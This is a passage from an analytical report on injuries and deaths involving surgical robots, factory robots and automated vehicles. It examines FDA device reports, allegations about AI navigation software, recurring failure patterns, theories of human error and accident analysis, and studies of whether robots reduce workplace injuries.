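Reported deaths were nine times as common in the first group, while the difference in injuries was small enough to be due to chance. If robot failures explained the extra deaths, injuries would probably have been much more common too. A more likely explanation is that complications are more often fatal in operations near the heart, lungs and major blood vessels. Surgeons in these fields also used robots less often and had less experience with them, according to the study.

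The rates for the first group are approximate because the manufacturer did not publish separate operation totals for these specialties. The researchers assumed that nearly all operations outside gynaecology, urology and general surgery were in this group.

### Did the robot cause the harm?

The reporting duty covers harm that a device may have caused, so a filing is not proof that the device caused the harm or an admission of fault. Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of the reports in the 2016 study. They know the equipment well but have a financial and legal interest in how people interpret an accident.

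The software found a malfunction in only five of the 144 death reports. The researchers also read the 86 death reports filed up to 2012 and recorded the cause each filer gave. This was a known risk or complication of surgery in 43 cases, the patient's existing health in ten, and a mistake by the surgeon or staff in six. The other 27 reports contained too little information to classify. At least 64 of the patients died after the operation, often from infection or bleeding, which makes it harder to link their deaths to the robot.

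Malfunctions were much more common in the injury reports up to 2012, appearing in 254 of 410. But a reported malfunction may not have caused the harm. In one death report from December 2012, a pair of forceps did not move properly during an operation to remove fibroids from the womb. Nobody noticed any harm at the time, but the patient later returned to hospital with a perforated bowel and died. The summary does not establish whether the faulty forceps, another instrument or a complication unrelated to the fault caused the perforation.

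A longer filing can leave just as much open. In July 2008, a surgical team was using a da Vinci S for a heart bypass operation when the system stopped with error code 23, which means that two parts of the machine could not communicate reliably. Alemzadeh and colleagues reproduce the report, which describes these events:

1. The team called Intuitive for help and restarted the system. The error cleared, then came back.
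2. The team switched off the robotic arm that held the camera and continued the operation.
3. Someone moved the camera by hand for the next five or six hours.
4. The carbon dioxide that kept the chest cavity open escaped or stopped flowing. The heart pushed up against the camera twice, tearing the right ventricle.
5. The surgeon opened the chest, stitched the tears and finished the bypass. The operation took 14 hours, and afterwards the patient needed a breathing tube through the neck.

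Intuitive's investigation traced the error to the electronics of the camera arm. The company's engineer replaced the suspect circuit boards and tightened the connections, which got the robot working again. Because the engineer did both, the repair could not show whether a board or a loose connection had caused the error.

The electronic fault led the team to hold the camera by hand, but it did not injure the patient directly. The tears happened hours later, when the gas failed. The report does not state why the gas failed, whether anyone noticed in time, or why the surgeon did not convert earlier. The researchers tried to fill these gaps with a formal analysis of the whole system, but many of their suggestions about what the team knew or believed end in question marks. The filing also contains an impossible date, since it describes the hospital using the repaired robot without further trouble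 in 2007, a year before the accident.

Someone could fairly blame the circuit board, the gas supply, the lack of guidance for the team or the decision to continue, but MAUDE lists the event only as an injury.

### Which problems persist in newer robots?

The number of filings has grown greatly. In *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, Hsieh and Huang (2025) found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, a period in which surgeons performed an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations. The reports include 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations.

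These rates are lower than the earlier study's 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, but they are not directly comparable because the earlier study divided by US operations only. The 15.9 million appears to be a worldwide total, since Intuitive counted about 2.7 million da Vinci operations in 2024 alone.

The newer study also found that the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single opening, had about 30 times the reported injury rate of the widely used X and Xi models and six times the death rate. The gap could reflect the design, but surgeons may also use the SP for different operations, and a newer product may attract more reports per problem. Hsieh and Huang call for registries that follow patients from the start, which would help separate these explanations.

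The manufacturer's logs show higher rates of conversion and abandonment than the filings do. Pham (2025), in *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety*, summarises an analysis of 1.8 million X and Xi operations in 2022. The system generated a troubleshooting alert in 2.45% of them. Surgeons converted 50 operations per 100,000 and abandoned 70, compared with 21.8 and 2.1 in Hsieh and Huang's count of filings. The models and years differ, but MAUDE probably misses many interruptions.

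The proportion of filings that report harm also depends on how researchers choose them. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* used 4,568 filings from 2013 to 2023 and classed 46% of them as harmful to the patient. In Hsieh and Huang's much larger set, injuries and deaths made up about 14%. The "harm" group also includes a case in which the surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, so the 46% figure is not a measure of harm caused by robots.

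Instrument damage remains common. According to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, gynaecology filings from 2010 to 2020 mostly concerned accessories rather than the robot itself. *Retention of a Detached Robotic Scissors Tip Cover in the Abdominal Wall*, a 2026 case report, describes a cover that slid out of position and came off inside a patient. The cover insulates the end of the scissors to prevent arcing. Its failure can therefore contribute to both main instrument problems in the 2000–2013 data.

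Sudden shutdowns also persist. *Citizen Petition* (2026) asks the FDA to seek a recall of the da Vinci 5, Intuitive's newest model in the filings, over power failures during surgery. The petitioners narrowed their search to 50 MAUDE reports on the model from 2025 and judged that between 17 and 35 involved the problem. In one, a surgeon was removing lymph nodes near large blood vessels in the chest when the system announced that it was about to shut down. The screens went black and the arms froze. The surgeon completed the operation after a restart.

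In another report, the surgeon took a foot off the pedal as the system shut down, but the instrument kept delivering energy for two or three seconds. The patient was unharmed. An Intuitive engineer reproduced a fault at the hospital and replaced a part. The laboratory could not reproduce the problem with that part, and the company had not found a root cause.

The petition is an advocacy document, and most of the reports it quotes describe delays or conversions without injury. But a warning Intuitive sent hospitals in December 2024 supports its central concern. The company said power fluctuations could interrupt the system and damage its circuit boards, and advised hospitals to unplug equipment daily or install backup power supplies. The petitioners want a fix inside the robot because these precautions depend on each hospital. They also note that the da Vinci 5 houses the insufflator in the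 same tower as the vision system, so one power failure could cut off both the picture and the gas. In 2008, a loss of gas brought the heart into contact with the camera.

Similar problems occur with another manufacturer's teleoperated robot, the Senhance system. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* reports malfunctions in 3.4% of 295 hysterectomies with this robot, mostly in the console, monitor or camera. Surgeons also recorded limited movement in a quarter of the operations and collisions in 7.8%. Because the study followed every operation at two hospitals, these percentages are more useful than a count of voluntary or selective reports.

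Orthopaedic robots can also cut the wrong bone or the wrong amount of it, but hardware failures are more common. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events in MAUDE from 2017 to 2021, of which 56% were hardware failures during surgery. For VELYS, a robot used in knee replacement, *Use of the VELYS Robotic‐Assisted Solution in knee arthroplasty* cites 159 US reports, including 69 mechanical failures and 49 inappropriate bone cuts.

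By contrast, *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) found one VELYS report among 140 on robotic joint replacement. The difference probably depends more on how many surgeons in each country used the system and how they reported problems than on how well it worked.

### What happened after machine learning was added?

Machine learning can affect surgery without moving an instrument. Software may misidentify parts of the body in a scan or suggest a wrong route, and a surgeon who trusts it may then injure the patient.

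The most serious allegations concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It is not a robot, but surgeons use it to guide their instruments. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before its seller, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021. By November 2025, the FDA had received at least 100 more, involving at least ten injured patients. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had shown an instrument in the wrong place.

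Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations in 2022 and 2023 are suing. Each says that an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, led to the stroke and that TruDi's AI contributed. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of it. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, and the lawsuit says he had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify these claims because a court order protects the supporting documents.

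Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the filings show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

Reports rose from about three a year to about 25, which is a good reason to investigate but does not show that the AI made TruDi more dangerous. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation would have stayed about the same. Publicity or lawsuits could also have prompted some reports.

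The nature of the alleged errors also makes it hard to tell whether the machine learning caused them. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports concern the position of an instrument, which TruDi already displayed before 2021. The new software might have disrupted that function, but the tracking equipment could also have been faulty or misaligned with the patient. To identify the cause, investigators would need the software version, the features in use and a recording of what the surgeon saw.

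Imaging software raises the same difficulty. A June 2025 filing alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, mislabelled parts of the fetus, but it did not mention any harm to a patient. The software's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. Checking the allegation would require the images and their labels, which a short written description can't replace.

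Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 across all medical devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may describe broken hardware, or the person filing may not have known that software was involved.

According to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, MAUDE's main category for software problems covers both conventional programs and AI systems. A display bug and a model's misreading of a scan can therefore receive the same top-level code, so that code alone can't distinguish AI failures from other software failures.

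### How autonomous are surgical robots now?

Most surgical robots in use have very little autonomy. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified the robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023 on a five-level scale, separate from the one for cars. At Level 1, the surgeon has complete control. At Level 3, the robot can perform a task while the surgeon supervises and is ready to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) puts 86% of cleared robots at Level 1, including the da Vinci, and 6% at Level 3. It reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human patients.

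The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, includes the deaths, injuries and malfunctions from the 2000–2013 filings. Its entry *Collection of Robotic Surgery Malfunctions* describes them as alleged harm from an "AI system" developed by Intuitive. The filings are poor evidence about AI because the great majority concern machines whose movements a surgeon directed, and many describe broken instruments.

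Some machines carry out part of a treatment by themselves. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) gives three examples. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the tissue underneath. Some orthopaedic robots mill bone to fit an implant, and radiosurgery machines deliver a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain.

The article places the eye lasers and bone-milling robots at Level 4, although other definitions reserve that level for machines that complete whole procedures with minimal human help. In all three examples, clinicians approve the plan in advance and supervise while the machine carries it out. A bone-milling robot can work as designed and still remove the wrong bone if the plan is wrong or does not line up with the patient's body.

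## Which failure patterns recur across factories, roads and operating rooms?

In both factories and traffic, machines have stopped and then moved again while someone was in danger, and have kept harming a person after the first contact. Surgical records mostly describe broken parts, largely because the FDA requires reports of malfunctions, while workplace agencies ask only about injuries and deaths.

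### Seven patterns

The patterns below describe how harm happens. They are not official codes, and one accident can fit several. Four of them fit the 2023 San Francisco crash in which a Cruise car hit a woman, stopped and then dragged her.

In one recurring pattern, a machine stops, someone comes within its reach, and it starts again before they are clear. The strongest evidence comes from workplaces, including the deaths in Alabama and South Korea and the one under a laser-guided forklift. OSHA's *Case Study 2* describes a non-fatal example. A worker entered a robot cage without lockout to free the robot's jammed arm and tripped an electric eye, a sensor that detects a broken light beam. The robot struck the worker's arm and injected it with grease. The employer argued that lockout was unnecessary because the robot could not move once the gate was open.

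A control system can also fail to detect a person or classify them as something else. The best-documented case is the Tempe crash, in which Uber's software kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle. Factory cases are simpler, such as the Nebraska platform that came down because a light beam could not distinguish a foot from a box. In surgery the patient is always present, so the nearest equivalent is software that mislabels part of the body.

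Harm sometimes continues after first contact because the machine keeps pushing or moves off with the person trapped. The die-casting robot of 1984 kept pressing on its operator's chest. Sanderson and colleagues report that the coroner saw no outward signs of crushing and that X-rays were clear, which suggests that the prolonged pressure killed him rather than the blow. *Working with robots* (Etherton and Collins, 1990) describes a similar death at a car-parts plant in October 1986. During a normal programmed move, a robot knocked a 51-year-old operator onto a conveyor and held him there by the chest until he suffocated. The company later added a time limit to the program that cuts the robot's power if a movement takes too long.

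Confusion over control arises when people or programs share a machine or space and at least one acts on wrong information about what the others are doing. Michigan State University's *Case 404* describes a maintenance technician on a welding line working on the Cell 3 robot while standing in Cell 2. She had the Cell 3 robot's teach pendant, but the Cell 1 robot was still running. It brought in a part and crushed her head. In Tempe, the one-second braking delay relied partly on an operator who was looking down.

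A safeguard may fail to protect anyone because someone has bypassed it, switched it off or put it in the wrong place. The robots that killed workers in 1984 and 1986 both had barriers with interlocked gates, but openings in the barriers let people walk in without touching the gates. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

Physical components break, wear out or lose power, and surgical filings contain thousands of examples. A broken part is seldom the reported cause of a factory death, but these deaths often begin with a minor fault that stops the line and leads someone to enter the robot's work area.

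Finally, one software fault can be present in many machines. Waymo's school-bus recall covered 3,067 cars with the same defect. None of the factory accidents described so far clearly involved a fault shared this way.

| Pattern | Factories and warehouses | Roads | Operating rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion resumes with a person exposed | Strong | One well-documented injury | No clear case |
| Person missed or misclassified | Several deaths | Strong | Allegations about navigation and imaging software |
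| Harm continues after contact | Two investigated deaths | One well-documented injury | Weak: one report of energy staying on, no injury |
| Confusion over control | Strong | Strong | Weak: one detailed filing |
| Safeguard defeated or badly placed | Strong | One investigated death | Some: insulating covers that slip or come off |
| Physical component failure | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| One software fault in many machines | None found | Strong | Weak: a recall over software crashes |

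A weak entry may mean that the failure is rare in that setting, or only that nobody has to report it.

### How much of the difference comes from the filing rules?

Every Severe Injury Report involves an injury, so even a rough comparison should use only the surgical filings that also involve harm. Of the 10,624 filings that Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed, only 1,535 (14%) were labelled as injuries or deaths, and their causes look very different from those in the full set.

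| Surgical filings, 2000–2013 | Number | Share with a malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,624 | At least 76% |
| Injuries | 1,391 | At most 33% |
| Deaths | 144 | 3% |

The 76% is the share that filers labelled as malfunctions. The 33% comes from adding up the injury reports in each malfunction category, which counts some reports more than once, so the true share may be lower. The 33% also depends heavily on the surge of filings in 2013, since up to 2012, 62% of injury reports involved a malfunction. With either figure, malfunctions would make up a smaller share of the surgical record under a workplace-style rule.

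The set of crash reports would shrink by a similar amount if it included only crashes with injuries. Nobody was hurt in 108 of the 130 ADS crashes in NHTSA's early summary, so at most 22 (17%) would remain. Many of the minor rear-end collisions that now dominate the crash data would be left out.

Factories would appear to have far more malfunctions if they had to report them under the FDA's rule. Portside's *Inside Alabama's Auto Jobs Boom*, a repost of a 2017 Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes bolts often getting stuck in the robot that killed Regina Elsea. Michigan State University's *Case 318*, about another death on a car-parts line, also mentions frequent stoppages. If a line stopped twice a day for 250 working days and injured one person in that time, reporting every stoppage would produce 500 malfunction reports and one injury report. Component failure would then look like the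 main problem.

Filing rules do not explain every difference. A surgical robot is meant to work inside a patient, so it has no real equivalent of a worker entering a cell at the wrong moment. Robotaxis in one fleet run the same software, so a fault can repeat across them, while two factory robots of the same model may run completely different programs. But the missing factory entry for repeated software faults could also be a gap in the records. Short injury narratives rarely give a software version, so the same fault at two plants would look like two unrelated accidents.

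The percentages therefore can't show whether broken parts are a bigger problem in surgery than in factories. The records are more useful for comparing how particular accidents happened.

### What does "human error" explain?

Investigators in all three settings often conclude that somebody made a mistake. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and a co-author of the surgical study, thinks this conclusion usually ends an investigation too early. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) notes that investigations blame operators for 70–80% of accidents. But workers almost never follow written procedures exactly, because they also have to save time and meet targets. An investigator can therefore nearly always find a broken rule after an accident, whether or not it explains much.

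The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is often to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. People also lose skills they seldom use, and the better the automation works, the less practice its operator gets. When the operator does have to take over, the situation is likely to be unusual.

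Uber's test car in Tempe fits this argument well, since one person had to watch a system that usually worked. In factories, the work left to people is mostly clearing jams and finding faults. Taubitz, a safety specialist quoted by Anandan, estimates that probably 95% of repairs after a breakdown need the power on at some point. Automation has taken over the repetitive loading, but workers must judge when to shut the machine down completely during a repair, and a wrong judgement can be fatal.

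In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how operators take the blame after an accident for a system they had little control over. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operators protect the technology and its makers.

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This fits the pattern of blame that Elish describes, but the outcome alone does not show that the blame was unfair. Bainbridge's argument explains why a person's attention would drift during hours of monitoring, but it is a weaker excuse for streaming a television programme.

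Leveson objects that any chain of events has earlier links, so the "root cause" depends on where the investigator stops. The Alabama death shows how much this matters. The details come from Portside and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* (2020).

- Elsea went into the cell with a tool to clear a fault, without locking out the machine.
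- OSHA alleged that the company, Ajin, had never given the workers their own locks or trained them to use them. Ajin contested this.
- In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without lockout at least five times in front of supervisors, who did nothing. Supervisors did the same themselves on two other occasions.
- Her team had called maintenance, but nobody came. The team had a quota of 420 frames per shift and seldom made more than 350.

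An investigator who stopped at the first item would record operator error as the cause. One who stopped at the third would record poor supervision, and one who stopped at the fourth would record production pressure and a shortage of maintenance staff. All of these findings are compatible with the facts.

Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout rule, and the judge ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to Elsea's estate. The company had written lockout procedures but had known for at least two years that supervisors were not enforcing them effectively.

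### The case for holding individuals responsible

Some rule-breaking is harder to blame on the system. The operator killed in 1986 had nine years' experience with his robot, and it had struck him on the head ten months earlier when he entered its area while it was running. The company added an interlocked gate and told him again to stop the robot before going in. He went in without stopping it, and nobody knows why. Etherton and Collins concluded that experience would not protect some operators unless employers also disciplined workers who failed to use the safeguards.

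The Michigan gantry death of 2001 is probably the strongest case for individual responsibility. MIFACE reports that the worker had clocked out when he climbed to the top of the machine, where there was no ladder or platform. He had shown that he understood lockout, and the company had told its employees to stay out of the area.

Fairness to other people is also a reason to hold individuals responsible. Someone who resets a robot without checking the cell risks a colleague's life, so the colleague can reasonably expect that person to answer for it. And if pressure from above excuses every worker, it can also excuse the managers, who have bosses and targets too. A theory of accidents under which Ajin's supervisors can't be held responsible would be missing something important.

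Blaming a worker for breaking a rule makes most sense when the worker had the training, equipment and time to follow it, and the employer enforced it. Similarly, under US law, an employer that blames employee misconduct to defend itself against a safety citation must show that it had a rule, taught it, looked for violations and acted on those it found. Ajin would have struggled to meet that standard.

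Blaming a worker, even fairly, may do little to prevent the next accident. After the deaths in 1984 and 1986, both companies closed the openings and put up fences about six feet high. These fences would have made it much harder for either man to walk in, regardless of how well he knew the rules. The gantry worker's employer had trained him in lockout but had never identified the robot's path as a hazard. Even if he was reckless, the company may still have needed a barrier.

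### A restart accident, step by step

Leveson developed her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), to avoid singling out one event in the chain that leads to an accident. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a control problem. The system must obey constraints such as "the robot must not run automatically while someone is in the cell", and an accident means the controls failed to enforce one of them.

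A controller can be a computer, a person or an organisation. It issues control actions, such as a command to move, and receives feedback, such as a signal from a gate. It also has a process model, which is its current picture of the system. This can be a person's belief or as little as a few values stored in a computer. If the picture is wrong, the controller can cause an accident by doing what would be right if the picture were accurate.

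Leveson's 2004 paper describes a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had instructions that if a fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all controls unchanged. A gearbox signalled low oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the flow low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, although every component had worked as specified.

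In lecture slides on the method, Thomas (2018) lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

1. A controller does not give an action that safety requires.
2. It gives an action that is dangerous.
3. It gives a potentially safe action too early or too late.
4. It stops the action too soon or continues it for too long.

CAST, the version of the method for analyzing past accidents, applies these ideas to each controller in turn. For each controller, the analyst records its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context and the flaws in its process model, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

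In Michigan State University's Case 318, a 38-year-old technician looked after robots on part of a car-parts assembly line. One robot moved parts to a storage rack, and his co-workers said it had problems when its sensors did not detect a part there. An alarm sounded, and he apparently went in through a gate that should have shut down the cells when it opened. He did not put his lock on the gate's interlock key. While he was kneeling in front of the rack, the robot activated and its clamp pinned him against a part. His co-workers found the gate closed, the key inserted and the cell in automatic mode.

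The table below is a partial reconstruction. The published account does not state what anyone was thinking, so some entries are inferences.

| Controller | Responsibility | Feedback available | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell control system | Keep the robot still while anyone is inside | Gate closed, key inserted, automatic mode on | Ready for production, which implied an empty cell |
| Technician | Lock the key before going in | An alarm and, presumably, a robot standing still | Probably that the robot would not move |
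| Whoever put the cell back into automatic | Check that nobody is inside | Unknown | Probably that the cell was empty |
| Employer | Write procedures, train staff and inspect the work every year | Earlier citations for the same failures | Unknown |
| State safety regulator | Make the employer correct violations | Its own earlier inspections | Unknown |

The technician did not apply a lock needed for safety, which is the first type of unsafe action on Thomas's list. The control system commanded a movement that was dangerous because someone was there, which is the second type.

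The mistaken assumption that the cell was empty came partly from the equipment's design. The control system allowed the machine to run when the gate was closed, even though someone could still be inside. The technician's lock was meant to correct this weakness by keeping the key out of the gate until he left. He did not use it, and the system apparently had no other way to detect him. In the December 2024 death that SAFTENG describes, the colleague who reset the machine wrongly believed the cell was empty.

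It is unclear who closed the gate. If a colleague did, investigators would want to know whether the colleague could see the rack from the gate and whether anyone had told them the technician was inside. If the technician closed it himself, they would want to know whether technicians often did this to test a repair.

### What would a single cause code miss?

The simplest records describe such a death in a few words. A typical entry in OSHA's accident list is "Employee Dies From Chest Injuries When Crushed By Robot Arm". The CFOI code for a worker caught in running machinery during maintenance is slightly more informative because it identifies the type of work. A code for "lockout not used" would come closest to explaining the accident, but the obvious response to it would be to retrain the technicians.

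The control analysis of Case 318 suggests other remedies. The company could fit a scanner that detects a person inside the cell, or put the restart button where its user can see the whole area. It could also repair the unreliable sensing at the rack, so that technicians need to go in less often. The regulator had previously cited the company for lacking lockout procedures, for inadequate training and for skipping the annual inspection. The regulator's earlier enforcement had therefore not worked, and a code for the technician's behaviour could not record that failure.

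Co-workers and rescuers also had trouble freeing trapped workers. In one case, co-workers could not move the robot with a teach pendant, so they unbolted the rack from the floor and pulled it away. In 1984, rescuers had to fetch a second pendant, and in Alabama nobody there knew how to make the robot release Elsea. Preventing contact is better, but a robot that can trap a person also needs a release that any co-worker can use.

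Leveson's method needs far more evidence than a short injury report contains, and a company cannot tell from a list of five controllers which problem to fix first. Leveson writes that very few scientific comparisons with older methods exist. In the one she considers most useful, a team using conventional methods analysed a fertiliser plant before it opened and made 436 recommendations, but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. That comparison tested ways of predicting accidents, not ways of explaining them afterwards.

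Case 404 shows why it is worth looking beyond the obvious violation. The technician who died had not locked out the neighbouring robots. Doing so would have saved her, and the regulator's only citation was for lockout. But the line's program was also supposed to prevent the robots from Cells 1 and 3 from being in Cell 2 at the same time, and both were there when she died. The citation does not address how that happened. If the cause was a fault in the program, retraining the staff would not have fixed it.

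## Can the records show whether robots are safer than what they replace?

The records provide fairly strong evidence on this question for Waymo's robotaxis on city streets and much weaker evidence for factory robots. The difference is mostly in the exposure data, which researchers need to turn a count into a rate. Waymo knows how many miles its cars drive, but nobody knows how many hours people spend within reach of industrial robots.

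An injury count without a denominator can be misleading. If a factory goes from 10 robots to 40 and from two injuries a year to four, injuries per robot have halved even though total injuries have doubled. The best denominator depends on the setting.

| Setting | Useful denominator | Problem with a simpler one |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | Hours people spend within reach, split by task | A robot that nobody approaches adds to the number of robots but not to the danger |
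| Collaborative applications | Hours in which a person and a moving robot share a space | A cobot may work alone for most of a shift |
| Mobile robots | Hours or miles driven near people | An empty aisle and a busy one count the same |
| Automated vehicles | Miles on similar roads | Crashes per mile differ between city streets and freeways |
| Surgical robots | Operations of the same kind on similar patients | Heart operations are riskier than most others, with or without a robot |

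Judging whether robots are safer than what they replaced requires an injury rate for the old way of working as well as one for the robots. Both rates should cover the same output. Suppose welding by hand injures five people for every 100,000 car bodies, and welding by robot injures one, a maintenance technician. The robot is safer per car. But the technician may spend only a few hours a year inside the cell, and each of those hours could be more dangerous than an hour of hand welding.

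### Flat deaths and growing robot numbers

Robot-related deaths in the US barely changed over 26 years. Layne counted seven from 1992 to 1997, then nine, nine, seven and nine in the next four five-year periods. *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of robots per US manufacturing worker rose about eightfold over three decades. Manufacturing employment fell over that time, so the total number of robots grew less than eightfold, but it still multiplied.

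Deaths per robot therefore almost certainly fell. Recorded deaths rose from 19 in the first 13 years to 22 in the last 13, but counts this small vary by chance, and the underlying number could have changed by anything from a one-third fall to a doubling. Even a doubling would be slower than the growth in robots. Longer descriptions in later records also made robot deaths easier to find, so the real decline per robot may be steeper than it looks.

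Deaths per robot can fall even if entering a robot cell remains as dangerous as before. A plant with four times as many robots may not send people into cells four times as often, especially if newer robots jam less.

Deaths involving machines in general fell over much of the same period. Marsh and Fosbroke (2015) counted 14,625 such deaths in *Trends of Occupational Fatalities Involving Machines, United States, 1992–2010*. The death rate fell by an average of 2.8% a year (95% confidence interval 2.4% to 3.2%), and the rate for stationary machines fell by 3.5% a year. Layne's count of robot deaths for the same years is between 25 and 32, or about one for every 500 machine deaths.

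The death trends for robots and other machines cannot show which kind is safer to work with, or even that other machines became safer while robots did not. Marsh and Fosbroke divided deaths by the hours of all US workers, including those who never touch a machine, so their rate falls when people move from factories to offices, even if every machine stays equally dangerous. That shift doesn't explain the whole decline, since the stationary-machine rate within manufacturing also fell, by 5.8% a year from 2003 to 2010. But factories were adding robots and may have been retiring some older machines, so the trends may partly reflect how many of each were in use.

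Ohio's record seems more encouraging. Robot-related compensation claims there fell 51% between 2001 and 2020, and lost-time claims fell 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all the employers.

The fall in Ohio's robot injury claims has other possible explanations. The steepest drop was in manufacturing, from 68 claims in 2001 to 23 in 2020, and Ohio lost roughly a third of its factory jobs over those years. Many plants also closed temporarily in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Robot claims may also have followed the national decline in workplace injuries and illnesses, which fell from 5.0 per 100 full-time workers in private industry in 2003 to 2.7 in 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

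### Do injuries fall where robots arrive?

Economists have instead compared all workplace injuries in places that gained many robots with those in places that gained few. This captures the injuries that robots prevent as well as the ones they cause. Robot accident records omit prevented injuries, such as the back injuries that dozens of workers may avoid when a robot takes over heavy lifting.

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) used injury rates that US workplaces reported to OSHA from 2005 to 2011. The researchers had no data on which workplaces owned robots, so they estimated each area's exposure from its industries. If 20% of an area's workers made cars in 1990, and the national car industry later had 50 robots per 1,000 workers, this would add 10 robots per 1,000 workers to the area's exposure.

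Something else, such as a local boom, might affect both robot use and injuries. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted American robot use from robot growth in the same industries in nine European countries. A boom in Ohio is unlikely to affect how many robots Italian factories buy.

An increase in exposure of one standard deviation (1.34 robots per 1,000 workers) led to an estimated 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.8), a fall of about 16%. The actual increase in robots over the period was much smaller and accounts for about 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers.

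The effect appeared in manufacturing but not in sectors with few robots, as expected if robots caused it. Injury trends in the late 1990s were also similar in areas that later gained more robots and areas that gained fewer. But the study period includes the 2008–2009 recession, which hit car-making areas hard. Plants with fewer orders may run more slowly and lay off inexperienced workers, and both would reduce injuries. The researchers allowed for separate trends in each state, which would not fully account for a slump in one town. Their sample also left out small workplaces and low-hazard industries.

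Gihleb and colleagues found no clear effect on injuries that kept people off work. The reduction was in less serious cases, including those in which a worker moved to lighter duties. In a separate German analysis that followed individuals over time, they found that the same relative increase in exposure reduced reported disability by about 5% and physically demanding work by about 4%.

Ang and colleagues found that a 10% increase in robot exposure in 33 US states was associated with 0.9% fewer non-fatal injuries but 1.3% more deaths. They estimate that each year between 1996 and 2010, automation prevented about 33,000 non-fatal injuries and caused 42 additional deaths.

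The estimate for deaths is hard to reconcile with the death records. Layne found 41 robot deaths in 26 years, fewer than the additional deaths that Ang and colleagues attribute to automation in a single year. Layne's search missed some cases, but it is unlikely to have missed more than 95%. Ang and colleagues also found a significant increase in deaths involving tools and equipment, a category that includes ladders and hand tools, whereas most of Layne's robot deaths were coded under machinery. Automation might cause such deaths indirectly, for example by leaving people with the more dangerous jobs. Alternatively, the states that gained the most robots may have differed in some other way that the method did not account for.

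The Chinese evidence also conflicts. *Robot application and occupational injuries* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) found that injury rates in Guangdong cities rose for the first two years after robots arrived. After that, robots either had no significant effect or lowered the rate. Stronger local safety regulation reduced or removed the early increase. A likely reason for that increase is that workers and managers need time to learn to use the new equipment safely.

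In *Robots as Guardians*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that each additional robot per 1,000 workers prevented about 0.25 accidents and 0.035 deaths per 1,000 residents across Chinese cities from 2013 to 2019. They attribute more than 70% of the fall in deaths over the period to robots, a large share given that China's safety record was improving for many reasons. Officials in China have incentives to manipulate accident figures, so the researchers also used a household survey and internet searches about injury compensation, and both also suggested a benefit. The two studies may be compatible, since an early increase can disappear in an average over several years.

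*Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?* summarises a study that links the growth of robots in Europe between 2011 and 2019 with 4.3% lower death rates and 3.2% lower injury rates. The International Federation of Robotics, which represents robot makers, published the summary. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* reports that the benefit depends on the type of industry and on how well a country protects its workers. Together with the Guangdong result, this suggests that a robot's effect on safety depends partly on the workplace.

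### Severe and minor injuries in warehouses

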